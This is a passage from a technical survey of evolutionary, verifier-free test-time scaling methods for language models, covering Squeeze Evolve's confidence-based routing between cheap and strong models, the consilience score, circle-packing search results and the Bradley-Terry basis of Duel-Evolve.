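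The earlier growth condition helps explain why this simple filter works. The procedure still draws N groups, but from half as many candidates, so each survivor appears in eight groups on average instead of four, and discarded candidates appear in none. A correct answer now spreads if the model keeps it more than one time in eight. But the filter immediately removes any correct candidate that the model ranks in the lower half, while plain RSA would usually have given it several chances. Venkatraman and colleagues had suggested such a filter as future work, describing it as an explicit fitness function for a method that otherwise has none.

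## Squeeze Evolve: token confidence as a score and a mix of models

Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA) merges every group of candidates in the same way, with the same model. Squeeze Evolve, which Maheswaran and colleagues published in April 2026, keeps RSA's loop but estimates how uncertain each group is. It uses a strong, expensive model where the estimate suggests that model will help, and a cheaper one for most other merges. This is meant to cut cost and slow the loss of diversity from repeated merging.

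### Diversity collapse

Maheswaran and colleagues ran RSA with a single model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. In each round they measured the population's pass@N and how much the candidates differed in meaning. After the first few rounds, the two declined together.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the same pattern on LiveCodeBench a month earlier. Pass@N fell at each round of merging with both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The paper concluded that merging often discards or damages a correct candidate that looks different from the rest.

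A fall in diversity alone can be harmless, but a fall in pass@N means that correct answers were lost. The LiveCodeBench result is stronger evidence of this than the GPQA-Diamond result, because a program rarely passes a full set of hidden tests by luck. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses include the right letter 99% of the time, so part of the decline on GPQA-Diamond may just be a loss of lucky guesses.

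The variety of the first population also affects the final accuracy. Aggarwal and colleagues raised the sampling temperature for that population from 0.6 to 1.0 and left the merging temperature unchanged. Single candidates were about as accurate as before, but pass@k and the accuracy of the merged answers both rose. Over repeated rounds of merging, accuracy never exceeded the first population's pass@4.

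### Why the loop narrows

Some of the narrowing happens by chance. Suppose a model has no preferences and writes each new candidate by copying a randomly chosen old one. It will copy some candidates several times and others not at all, and the lost ones never return. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) derives that each round of copying removes on average 1/N of the current diversity. The paper is about models trained repeatedly on their own output, but the same arithmetic applies here. With N = 16 candidates, about 56% of the original diversity is left after nine rounds, and a lone correct candidate has a 36% chance of vanishing in the first round.

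Real models favour some solutions over others, which usually speeds this up. When a model merges four candidates, it keeps what it identifies as good, which is often close to what it would have written anyway. Such solutions are more common in the next round, so the model sees them more often and keeps them again. An outside scorer can interrupt this by giving a high score to a correct but unusual candidate. Without an outside scorer, the loop can only multiply solutions that the model can already identify as good.

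A simulation in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) separates the effects of scoring and diversity. It evolved 60 artificial agents, each with 12 genes, for 80 generations. When agreement replaced real fitness as the score, the population converged on a poor solution. With the real score but no protection for diversity, the population converged too early on a worse answer and lost its variety fastest. The author concedes that the first failure is built in, since a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. The simulation used genes rather than texts, but it suggests that preserving variety can't make up for a bad score.

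### Token confidence

Squeeze Evolve's main fitness signal comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. Token confidence measures how concentrated they are. Take the m most likely tokens at one position, with probabilities p_1 to p_m, and average their negative logarithms:

c = −(1/m) × (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_m).

Suppose m = 4. If the four probabilities are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the distribution is peaked, and c = (0.03 + 4.61 + 4.61 + 4.61) / 4, or about 3.46. If they are 25% each, the distribution is flat, and c is about 1.39. Nearly all of the 3.46 comes from the three unlikely tokens, so c is high when the alternatives are improbable. It doesn't depend on which token the software then draws.

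A candidate's confidence C is the average of c over all its tokens. Group confidence is the average of C over the K candidates in a group. A model can score its own candidates without an extra pass, because it already computed the probabilities while writing them. Scoring another model's candidate takes one pass over the finished text and no generation. In Maheswaran and colleagues' tests, scoring and routing together added 2.4–4.3% to the running time on average.

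The formula for c comes from *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DeepConf, a method for improving voting. That paper uses "group confidence" differently, to mean the average confidence over a window of consecutive tokens (typically 1,024 or 2,048) within one candidate. DeepConf samples many candidates and scores each one by its least confident windows or by its last 2,048 tokens. It then keeps only the top 10% or 90% and takes a vote weighted by confidence. Another version stops generating a candidate once its confidence drops below a threshold, which cut generated tokens by up to 84.7%.

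With 512 candidates per problem from GPT-OSS-120B, a plain vote scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. Keeping only the 10% with the most confident endings raised this to 99.9%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. On HMMT 2025, the same rule lowered the score from 92.9% to 88.9%, but it raised the score of a smaller model, DeepSeek-8B, from 69.6% to 83.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to high confidence in wrong reasoning, which they call a key limitation.

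The gains also seem to depend on having a large pool. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested similar scores with 128 candidates per question and found that they barely changed the vote's result. The exception was the 10% filter, which left only about 13 votes and did worse than it had with 512 candidates.

When a commercial interface doesn't provide token probabilities, Squeeze Evolve instead counts the distinct final answers in a group. Four candidates that answer 12, 12, 40 and 7 have a count of three. A high count indicates disagreement, much as low confidence indicates uncertainty. The count takes almost no computation and is easy to interpret. But like voting, it works only when answers can be compared, and it can't be used to detect when a group agrees on a wrong answer.

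### The routing rule

With the same standard settings as RSA, one problem goes through these steps:

1. The strong model writes all 16 candidates of the first population.
2. The procedure scores every candidate and draws 16 random groups of four.
3. It sends uncertain groups to the strong model for merging and confident groups to the cheap model.
4. Where a group already agrees, the procedure can skip the merge and take a plain vote or a random member of the group.
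5. The new candidates replace the old population, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

In the mathematics, coding and vision tests, every group goes to one of the two models. Only the ARC-AGI-2 runs use the voting option.

The percentile p controls how often the strong model merges. The threshold between confident and uncertain is the p-th percentile of group confidence on the current problem. At p = 10, the strong model merges about two of the 16 groups in each round. At p = 0, it writes only the first population, and the cheap model does everything after that.

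The router needs no training. Sakana AI's *Trinity*, by contrast, is a trained coordinator that assigns roles to several outside models, including checking whether a solution is complete and correct. It has fewer than 20,000 trainable parameters and reads the internal states of a small language model. Sakana AI trained it with an evolutionary algorithm because reinforcement learning gave too noisy a signal. A trained coordinator can learn what each model is good at, but someone must first collect tasks with known outcomes.

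### Why a cheap model can do most of the merging

The rule is based on two experiments. In one, Maheswaran and colleagues split the work between a strong and a weak model, then swapped their roles. On AIME 2025 they used two versions of Qwen3-4B, a "Thinking" version trained to reason at length and a weaker "Instruct" version. When the Thinking version wrote the first population and the Instruct version did all the merging, final accuracy was 88%. With the roles reversed, it was 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT 2025, the difference was only four points, 89% against 85%.

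This fits the earlier finding that merging mostly multiplies correct candidates that already exist. It also means the strong model contributes most in its first 16 calls, about a tenth of the total.

In the other experiment, mentioned earlier, merges rarely succeeded when all four inputs were wrong, succeeded more often with each additional correct input, and almost always succeeded when all four were correct. The strong and weak models did about equally well at both extremes. The strong model was consistently better only when one, two or three inputs were correct, so that the merger had to work out which ones to trust. An ideal router would therefore send mixed groups to the strong model and all others to the cheap, weak one.

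Maheswaran and colleagues also argue that a second model protects diversity, because models differ in their tendencies and mistakes. In both of their comparisons on GPQA-Diamond, diversity and pass@N stayed higher and steadier with Squeeze Evolve than with one model. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports a loosely similar result in model training. Groups of one or two models deteriorated markedly over ten rounds of training on their own output, while a group of 16 started out worse but improved. Squeeze Evolve involves no training, though, and two models is at the low end of that range.

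A mix of models doesn't protect diversity if one of them merges everything. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) describes a run in which three models proposed solutions to an optimisation problem and another call combined them. The combining model kept a trivial constant solution and dropped a more structured one. This choice was right by score, though the model's mathematical argument for it was wrong. But it meant that no later step could improve on the structured solution. Running the models without the combining step preserved the different strategies. Squeeze Evolve is less exposed to this problem, since each merge reads only four of the 16 candidates, but at p = 0 one model still does all the merging.

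### Accuracy and cost

The table shows some of Maheswaran and colleagues' results, averaged over four runs, with the cost per problem in brackets. "Alone" means RSA using only that model. MMMU-Pro and BabyVision are benchmarks made up of questions about images.

| Benchmark | Cheap model | Strong model | p | Cheap alone | Strong alone | Squeeze Evolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5 mini | 30 | 90.6% ($0.17) | 94.2% ($0.89) | 95.4% ($0.50) |
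| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5 mini | 0 | 90.6% ($0.17) | 94.2% ($0.89) | 92.7% ($0.30) |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 80.8% ($0.23) | 89.7% ($0.41) | 92.0% ($0.25) |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 80.8% ($0.23) | 89.7% ($0.41) | 87.9% ($0.22) |
| HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | GPT-5 mini | 0 | 58.9% ($0.35) | 93.3% ($0.94) | 87.6% ($0.51) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0 | 72.5% ($0.23) | 74.0% ($0.57) | 75.9% ($0.32) |
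| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5 mini | 0 | 75.5% ($0.10) | 85.0% ($0.52) | 78.8% ($0.16) |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 68.9% ($0.14) | 75.9% ($0.44) | 75.6% ($0.22) |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0 | 46.1% ($0.19) | 64.2% ($0.82) | 59.1% ($0.51) |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen3.5-35B, text only | Kimi-2.5 Thinking | 0 | – | 78.6% ($1.04) | 79.1% ($0.46) |
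| BabyVision | Kimi-2.5 Instant | Kimi-2.5 Thinking | 0 | 36.6% ($0.29) | 43.2% ($2.05) | 41.6% ($0.81) |

Squeeze Evolve was 1.3 to 3.3 times cheaper than the strong model alone in every test. In some tests it was also more accurate, but the margins are too small to mean much. The 1.2-point gain on AIME 2025, for example, is about a third of a problem. It is safer to conclude that the method often matches the strong model's accuracy at about half the cost.

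A mix of models doesn't always match the strong model alone. Maheswaran and colleagues tried eight combinations of cheap model and p on GPQA-Diamond with GPT-5 mini as the strong model, and all eight scored 1.4 to 6.2 points below GPT-5 mini alone. On LiveCodeBench, the Qwen3-30B pair lost five points at p = 0. Losses tend to be larger when the cheap model is much weaker than the strong one and does all the merging.

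The HMMT results with the GPT-OSS pair show how much the first population matters. The cheap model alone scored 80.8% for 23 cents. Having the strong model write the first 16 candidates and merge about two groups per round raised the score to 92.0% and the cost to 25 cents.

On MMMU-Pro, only Kimi-2.5 Thinking received the images, which it used to write the first population. The cheap model then worked only from the text of the candidates. The result was as good as using Kimi throughout, so Kimi's descriptions of the images apparently contained most of what the later merges needed.

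For people who run their own hardware, the number of problems a fixed set of GPUs can process matters more. Having Qwen3-30B do most of the merges instead of Qwen3-235B increased this number by a factor of 4 to 10, and the GPT-OSS pair gained a factor of 1.4 to 3.4. The largest gains came at p = 0, sometimes with lower accuracy. On HMMT 2025, the Qwen pair ran more than ten times as fast, but its accuracy fell from 72.1% to 67.4%.

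Only the rows with p above zero use token confidence. When p = 0, the cheap model does every merge whatever the score, so those rows can't show whether token confidence works. They support the simpler idea of starting with a strong model and merging with a cheap one.

### ARC-AGI-2

The best-known result comes from the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 puzzles and allows two attempts at each answer. Google's Gemini interface doesn't return token probabilities, so the router used the number of distinct answers instead. Each population had four candidates, in groups of two. A plain vote settled the groups whose answers matched, and Gemini 3.1 Pro merged the candidates in the rest.

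| Method | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single run | 88.1% | $0.98 |
| RSA with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | $28.85 |
| Squeeze Evolve, Gemini 3.1 Pro only, full search | 97.5% | $7.74 |
| Squeeze Evolve, Gemini 3.1 Pro only, one round of merging | 94.2% | $5.62 |
| Squeeze Evolve, with Gemini 3 Flash added, one round of merging | 97.5% | $5.93 |
| Imbue, which writes and runs programs | 95.1% | $8.71 |
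| Confluence Labs, which writes and runs programs | 97.9% | $11.77 |

The cost fell from $28.85 with RSA to $7.74, even without a cheaper model. On most puzzles the candidates soon agreed, but RSA kept merging them. Accuracy also rose by about five puzzles, possibly because a vote keeps an agreed answer, while each further merge gives the model another chance to change it.

In the last Squeeze Evolve run, Gemini 3.1 Pro merged the groups with the most disagreement and Gemini 3 Flash merged those with less. A single round reached the first population's pass@k, so merging had closed the selection gap. Most of the $5.93 went on sampling, since four candidates cost about $3.90 at the single-run price. The paper doesn't give the score of a plain vote over those four candidates, which would show how much the merging added.

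### Confident and wrong

In August 2026, Kong and colleagues showed in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* that wrong answers can have higher token confidence than correct ones on hard problems. Across all of LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B's correct programs had higher average confidence than its wrong ones. But on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs averaged 9.03 and correct ones 8.79.

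The difference in averages is small, but the wrong programs also varied more, and some had extremely high confidence. Best-of-N therefore tends to pick one of these wrong programs. Sampling more candidates makes this worse, because a larger pool contains more of them.

Kong and colleagues attribute the reversal to when the confidence appears. High confidence at the end of a solution suggests that the reasoning has settled on an answer, but at the beginning of a hard problem it suggests that the model committed to an approach before considering others. In one of their examples, a programming problem about tree paths that may not repeat a value, only 4 of 128 programs were correct. For the program with the highest average confidence, the model assumed at once that the search should stop whenever a value repeats, and never reconsidered. For one of the correct programs, the model spent the first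 2,048 tokens questioning that assumption and found that a valid path could start again below the earlier occurrence of the value.

Their score, called consilience, rewards a rise in confidence:

S = C_final − α × C_initial.

C_initial and C_final are the average token confidence near the start and at the end of the reasoning. Each average covers either 20% of the reasoning's length or 2,048 tokens. The calculation skips the first 5% of the tokens, which are similar across candidates, and usually the written answer after the reasoning. The recommended α is 3. Suppose one candidate starts at 9 and ends at 12, and another starts at 8 and ends at 11. Their scores are 12 − 3 × 9 = −15 and 11 − 3 × 8 = −13, so the second ranks higher even though its confidence is lower at both the start and the end.

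The table shows the accuracy of the top-ranked candidate out of 64, using the version of the score that covers only the reasoning, in 2,048-token windows.

| Benchmark and model | Single sample | Highest average confidence | Highest consilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 65.7% | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B | 80.2% | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Next-80B | 55.3% | 53.2% | 60.4% |
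| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 47.8% | 54.9% | 57.1% |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5% | 68.0% | 80.7% |
| HMMT 2025, Qwen3-Next-80B | 52.6% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B | 71.8% | 71.7% | 73.8% |

Choosing by average confidence did worse than a random pick in six of the seven cases, while consilience did better in all seven, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs. Most of its advantage came from medium-difficulty problems. When LiveCodeBench was divided into thirds by difficulty, consilience with GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.6% on the middle third, compared with 74.9% for average confidence, and 17.2% on the hardest third, compared with 13.4%. Both methods scored close to 100% on the easiest third. Kong and colleagues set α and the 20% window using Qwen's results on LiveCodeBench and then kept them fixed, so that row is the least independent test.

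Consilience also helped a coding agent choose among 32 versions of each large edit, which raised the share of software bugs it fixed from 23.0% to 26.9% with GPT-OSS-120B.

When answers can be compared, voting is far better than picking one candidate by either score. On HMMT 2025, a plain vote with GPT-OSS-20B reached 92.7%, against 80.7% for picking the candidate by consilience. Using the scores to weight the votes added little in most cases. With Qwen3-Next-80B on AIME 2025, the best consilience weighting improved the vote from 76.0% to 82.7%, but weighting by final confidence alone gave 81.3%.

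Confidence may also be an indirect measure of length. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) used a small model of 1.5 billion parameters to sample 16 solutions to each of 500 problems from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and GSM8K. Mallappa then measured how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one to the same problem, where 50% is chance. The rate for DeepConf's lowest-window score was 58.5% on MATH500 and 62.5% on GSM8K, compared with 71.5% and 63.6% for preferring shorter solutions. After a statistical correction for length, the confidence score's rate fell to 48.6% and 52.0%.

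This is partly because confidence drifts slowly up and down through a solution, so a longer one has more chances to reach a low point. Squeeze Evolve avoids some of this by averaging confidence over the whole candidate instead of taking the minimum. But in Mallappa's test, average confidence also did no better than chance once the effect of length was removed. The test used one small model on fairly easy problems, so the result may not hold for the models Maheswaran and colleagues used.

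### Routing and choosing are different uses

A mistake in the confidence score does less harm in Squeeze Evolve than in best-of-N, where one confidently wrong candidate can become the answer. Squeeze Evolve averages confidence over a group of four candidates and uses the average to decide which model merges them. The groups are random, except in the circle-packing run, where confidence also influences which candidates go forward. If the router sends a difficult group to the cheap model, one of 16 merges may be worse, but the candidates in that group can still appear in others. Kong and colleagues' results therefore don't show that confidence fails as a routing signal.

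They do raise a doubt about how Squeeze Evolve sets its threshold. Because the percentile applies to each problem separately, the strong model gets about the same share of the merges on an easy problem as on a hard one. The router uses only differences in confidence between groups on the same problem, but much of the evidence that confidence tracks correctness comes from differences between problems. Maheswaran and colleagues report that on AIME 2025, groups with at least one correct candidate had clearly higher average confidence than groups with none. These averages seem to combine groups from all 30 problems, and easy problems would probably have both higher confidence and more correct candidates. Mallappa compared solutions to the same problem and found that confidence carried almost no information beyond length.

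Low confidence is also an imperfect criterion for choosing which groups go to the strong model, because that model merges better only when a group mixes correct and wrong candidates. If the least confident groups are the most likely to contain no correct candidate, as the AIME averages suggest, the router uses the strong model where neither model can do much. And on a hard problem where the wrong candidates are the confident ones, a group of three such candidates and one correct one may go to the cheap model, even though it needs the strong one.

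Counting distinct answers avoids some of this. Because the threshold is a fixed number, the strong model is used more on problems where answers disagree and not at all where they agree. Disagreement is also a more direct sign of a mixed group than confidence is. This may be part of why the ARC-AGI-2 savings were so large. But this count isn't available for programs or proofs, where confidence would be most useful.

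The benchmark results don't show how well confidence works for routing, because they compare the mix of models with using one model throughout. On HMMT 2025, moving from p = 0 to p = 10 with the GPT-OSS pair raised accuracy from 87.9% to 92.0% for three cents more. This shows that it helps to have the strong model do a few merges in each round, but any two groups might have worked as well. A fair test would compare confidence with a router that picks two of the 16 groups at random, which would cost the same, or with one that sends the groups with the longest candidates to the strong model.

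## Circle packing: one problem searched with and without a scorer

The goal of the circle-packing problem is to place 26 non-overlapping circles, which can differ in size, in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A computer can score a layout quickly, so researchers can search with and without a scorer and compare the results on the same scale.

A layout consists of 78 numbers: a centre (x_i, y_i) and a radius r_i for each circle. It is valid if every circle stays inside the square and no two overlap:

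r_i ≤ min(x_i, y_i, 1 − x_i, 1 − y_i), and r_i + r_j ≤ d_ij for every pair,

where d_ij is the distance between the two centres. As *ExpEvolve* (2026) sets out, for any given centres a standard method called linear programming finds the best radii exactly. The hard part is choosing the centres.

Even a simple layout scores fairly well. A 5 × 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1 has radii that sum to 2.5, and adding a small circle in one of the gaps raises the sum to about 2.541. The best known value before AlphaEvolve was 2.634, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). Packomania's table *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, last updated in August 2026, lists the current record as 2.635983.

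Nobody has proved that the record is optimal. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), or about 2.877. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) lowered this limit to 2.717, 3% above the record.

### Searching with measured scores

For this problem, each candidate in AlphaEvolve and its successors is a program that constructs a layout, and its score, the sum of the circles' radii, feeds into later prompts. OpenEvolve, an open-source system with the same basic design, can evolve several separate populations, called islands, in parallel. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) prints OpenEvolve's instructions for this problem, which include AlphaEvolve's result of 2.635 and hints, such as that a perfectly symmetrical layout may not be the best.

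ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, aims to reach good programs in fewer attempts. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, give each program a weight that determines how often it becomes the parent of a new one:

w = σ(10 × (F − m)) × 1 / (1 + n).

Here F is the program's score, m is the median score, n is the number of children the program has, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A program that scores 0.1 above the median but has four children gets a weight of 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.15. A median program with no children gets 0.5, so the search favors programs it has explored less.

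The scores also affect the prompts and the choice of language model. Each prompt includes the parent program's measured results and several other programs, some of them top scorers. ShinkaEvolve uses several language models and more often chooses those whose changes have raised the score. Every ten generations, a model summarises what has worked and adds recommendations to later prompts. The main run scored 150 programs.

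### Searching by confidence

Maheswaran and colleagues ran Squeeze Evolve on the same problem with GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. The search started with 128 programs and ran for 50 rounds, merging programs in groups of four. It didn't execute any programs, so the models weren't given scores or information about crashes.

Token confidence, a measure of how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, replaced the score. It helped decide which model merged each group, as in the mathematics, coding and vision tests, but here it also influenced which programs went forward. The chance of drawing a program was proportional to exp(C / 0.5), where C is its average confidence, so a program with 0.5 more confidence was about 2.7 times as likely to go forward. New programs joined the old ones instead of replacing them, so a good program could never disappear, whereas in Recursive Self-Aggregation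 (RSA) it can.

After the last round, Maheswaran and colleagues drew 128 programs from the accumulated pool, again favouring those with high confidence, and reported the highest score among them. The table shows their comparison and adds the distance to the current record.

| System | Models | When it uses scores | Sum of radii | Below the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | Several, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini | Throughout | 2.635982 | 0.000001 |
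| Squeeze Evolve | GPT-OSS-120B and 20B | At the end | 2.635896 | 0.000087 |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash | Throughout | 2.635862 | 0.000121 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Throughout | 2.634292 | 0.001691 |

Squeeze Evolve beat AlphaEvolve by 0.000034, or about 0.001%. Coming this close without measured scores is impressive, but the two systems it beat had already improved on these results. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), published three months before the Squeeze Evolve paper, lists a second version of AlphaEvolve at 2.635983. Packomania credits Yiping Wang with a 2.635977 layout from July 2025, found while reproducing OpenEvolve's example.

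Differences in the sixth decimal place can also come from the checker. ShinkaEvolve's main run allowed overlaps of up to one millionth. Lange and colleagues removed them by shrinking every radius by 0.00000001, which hardly changed their total. A separate run with an exact checker needed more samples and reached 2.635978.

### Using a scorer only at the end

The 2.635896 result doesn't count as verifier-free by the definition used here, because the final choice used a verifier even though the search did not. It is closer to pass@128 than to pass@1, since it shows that the models generated at least one good program but doesn't show that they could identify it.

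The best of 128 programs can be far better than a typical one. If only one program in 50 reached a given score, a draw of 128 would include at least one of them 92% of the time. Someone without a scorer would have to pick a program by confidence or at random, and would usually get a worse one. Maheswaran and colleagues report that both the average and the best program improved over the rounds, but the highest score alone doesn't show how good the average was.

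Squeeze Evolve also saved very little scoring. It ran up to 128 programs at the end, almost as many as the 150 that ShinkaEvolve wrote and scored. ShinkaEvolve used its scores to guide later proposals, while Squeeze Evolve generated over 40 times as many programs (128 in each of 50 rounds, or roughly 6,400), though with cheap models.

Scoring only at the end could still be useful when each test is slow, because all 128 tests can run at once. ShinkaEvolve has to wait for earlier results because it uses them to guide later attempts. When each test needs a huge amount of computation, even one final batch may be too much. Maheswaran and colleagues cite fusion research as a reason to search without a verifier, since a single plasma study can take more than 120 million CPU-hours.

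A search can also take a middle course and score only some of its candidates. *EvoAlloc* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to evaluate each new circle-packing program fully or discard it.

### What the programs do

The program that Squeeze Evolve found contains a scorer of its own. When it runs, it does the following:

1. It creates 320 starting layouts, mostly hexagonal grids with small random shifts, and uses linear programming to find the best radii for each.
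2. It keeps the six layouts with the largest sums and tries 1,800 random changes to each, recalculating the best radii every time. This stage uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.
3. It adjusts all 78 numbers of the best resulting layout together with a standard numerical optimiser, then shrinks any circles that still overlap.

One run therefore makes about 11,000 measurements of the exact quantity that the problem asks for. The language models had to write a good optimisation program without a scorer and without testing it. They didn't have to judge which layout was better, because the program used a scorer when it searched for a layout.

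This is possible because the problem statement fully defines the score, so a model can write the scorer itself. It can't do that for a written proof or a scientific hypothesis, because no short formula measures how good a candidate is. The result is therefore weak evidence that confidence could guide a search in those areas.

The searches with measured scores produced similar programs. ShinkaEvolve's program starts from a spiral of circles and combines simulated annealing with the same kind of numerical optimiser. The program in *EvoAlloc* tries five kinds of starting layout, then uses annealing and linear programming. These techniques are well known, so all the models' training data probably included them. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) used an off-the-shelf optimiser, without a language model, to raise the best sum for 32 circles from 2.93794, AlphaEvolve's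 first result, to 2.93957.

This may also explain why confidence helped somewhat. Token confidence tends to be high for predictable text, and a conventional optimisation program is predictable and effective here. On a problem that needed an unusual idea, preferring high confidence could steer the search away from that idea.

Maheswaran and colleagues measured the rank correlation between confidence and score, which shows whether more confident programs tend to score higher. They call it non-zero but weak and argue that it was enough to improve the programs over the rounds. However, RSA improves its candidates without any explicit score, so merging alone might have produced the same improvement. A run that selected programs at random would test this.

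Squeeze Evolve also began with a problem that people had studied for years. Packomania dates the first complete set of layouts for 1 to 100 circles to about 2011, though the coordinates were hard to find later. The problem is now a poor test of discovery for systems with web access. *EvoDuet* (2026) prints a search log in which the agent looks for the coordinates of the 2.635977 layout so that its next program can use them directly.

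### Closer comparisons

An experiment that isolates the effect of measured scores would have to keep the models, prompts and number of programs the same. Lange and colleagues come closer by comparing ways of choosing parents within ShinkaEvolve. In their best-of-N version, the models wrote every new program by changing the original one, with no feedback from earlier attempts. This version improved more slowly than those that used scores to choose parents. Always choosing the top scorer gave fast early gains that soon levelled off, and the weighted rule did best. But the best-of-N version couldn't build on earlier programs, while Squeeze Evolve can, so the comparison doesn't show how much is lost by removing only the scores.

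*Learning to Discover at Test Time* used the measured score to train the model itself, which goes further than putting the score in a prompt. It trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on this one problem, with the sum of the radii as the reward, and matched the best known layouts for both 26 and 32 circles.

Other work replaces the scorer with models' judgements. Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) propose that models write several scoring functions for a research problem and combine them by a weighted vote, with weights based on how the functions correlate. This could cancel out mistakes in individual functions, but not those that most of them share.

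In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models' judgements on circle packing. They used two program-search systems, ShinkaEvolve and ADRS, with Qwen3-8B writing the programs. A judge, either Qwen3-8B itself or Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each new program on its own or compared it with its parent. In the last version, the judge decided whether to keep a new program, and measured scores determined which programs became parents.

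| System | Judge | Measured scores only | Ratings only | Comparisons only | Comparisons and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADRS | Qwen3-8B | 1.92 | 1.87 | 1.94 | 2.25 |
| ADRS | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 2.25 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3-8B | 1.79 | 1.12 | 1.88 | 2.26 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 1.39 | 1.87 | 2.26 |

Comparisons alone did about as well as measured scores alone. The scores-only version doesn't use a judge, yet its results differ by 0.12 to 0.13 between the two rows for each system. This suggests that chance alone can cause differences of that size, and the gaps between comparisons and scores are no larger. Ratings did worse than comparisons in every row, especially with ShinkaEvolve. Combining comparisons and scores gave the best results, by a margin that chance is less likely to explain.

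But every result in the table is below the simple grid's 2.541. At this level, one program can beat another by a tenth or more, and a judge may be able to see why. Near the record, the differences are in the fourth decimal place or beyond, and a model probably could not detect them without running the programs.

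## Duel-Evolve: evolution guided by a model's pairwise preferences

In the circle-packing tests, a language model's judgements were more useful when it compared two programs than when it rated each one separately. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar et al., 2026) bases its search on such comparisons. A single language model writes the candidates and picks the better one in each pair it compares. A statistical model estimates each candidate's quality from these choices, and the search uses the estimates to decide which candidates to compare next and which to improve.

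### Why compare instead of rate

To compare two solutions, a model only has to find a difference that matters, whereas rating them out of ten requires a stable idea of what a seven means, applied consistently to every candidate. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), which proposes ranking research papers through comparisons, argues that they therefore depend less on calibration than ratings do.

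Ratings also tend to be too lenient. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, found that a model rating programs one at a time accepts most of the correct ones but also many of the wrong ones. On 500 pairs of programs from an olympiad training course, pairwise comparisons were 86% accurate, while separate ratings were 59% accurate.

Comparisons can still be very noisy. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which an older model, ChatGPT-3.5, judged the difficulty of test questions. Its comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.404 with the true difficulty, against 0.183 for absolute judgements. Even at the higher correlation, many questions are ranked in the wrong order, so a search needs a way to combine many unreliable comparisons.

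### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives each candidate i a strength a_i. The probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = exp(a_i) / (exp(a_i) + exp(a_j)).

Suppose candidates A, B and C have strengths of ln 9, ln 3 and 0, so their exponentials are 9, 3 and 1. A beats B with probability 9/(9+3), or 75%, and B beats C with probability 3/(3+1), also 75%. The two probabilities are equal because both gaps in strength are ln 3, or about 1.1. A beats C with probability 9/(9+1), or 90%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding the same number to all three strengths doesn't change them.

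In practice the calculation runs in reverse, from results to strengths. If A wins three of four comparisons with B, and B wins three of four with C, the best-fitting gap in strength is ln 3 for each pair. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even without a direct comparison. This is its advantage over counting wins, which treats a win over a weak opponent like a win over a strong one. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees* cites a 2024 study in which the two methods gave almost the same ranking when every pair had been compared, but Bradley-Terry did slightly better when some pairs were missing.

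Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same formula on a different scale and adjust the ratings after each match instead of fitting all the results together. Liu and colleagues use them in a variant of their method called Soft Elo. A candidate with rating R_c playing an opponent with rating R_o has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_o − R_c) / 400)),

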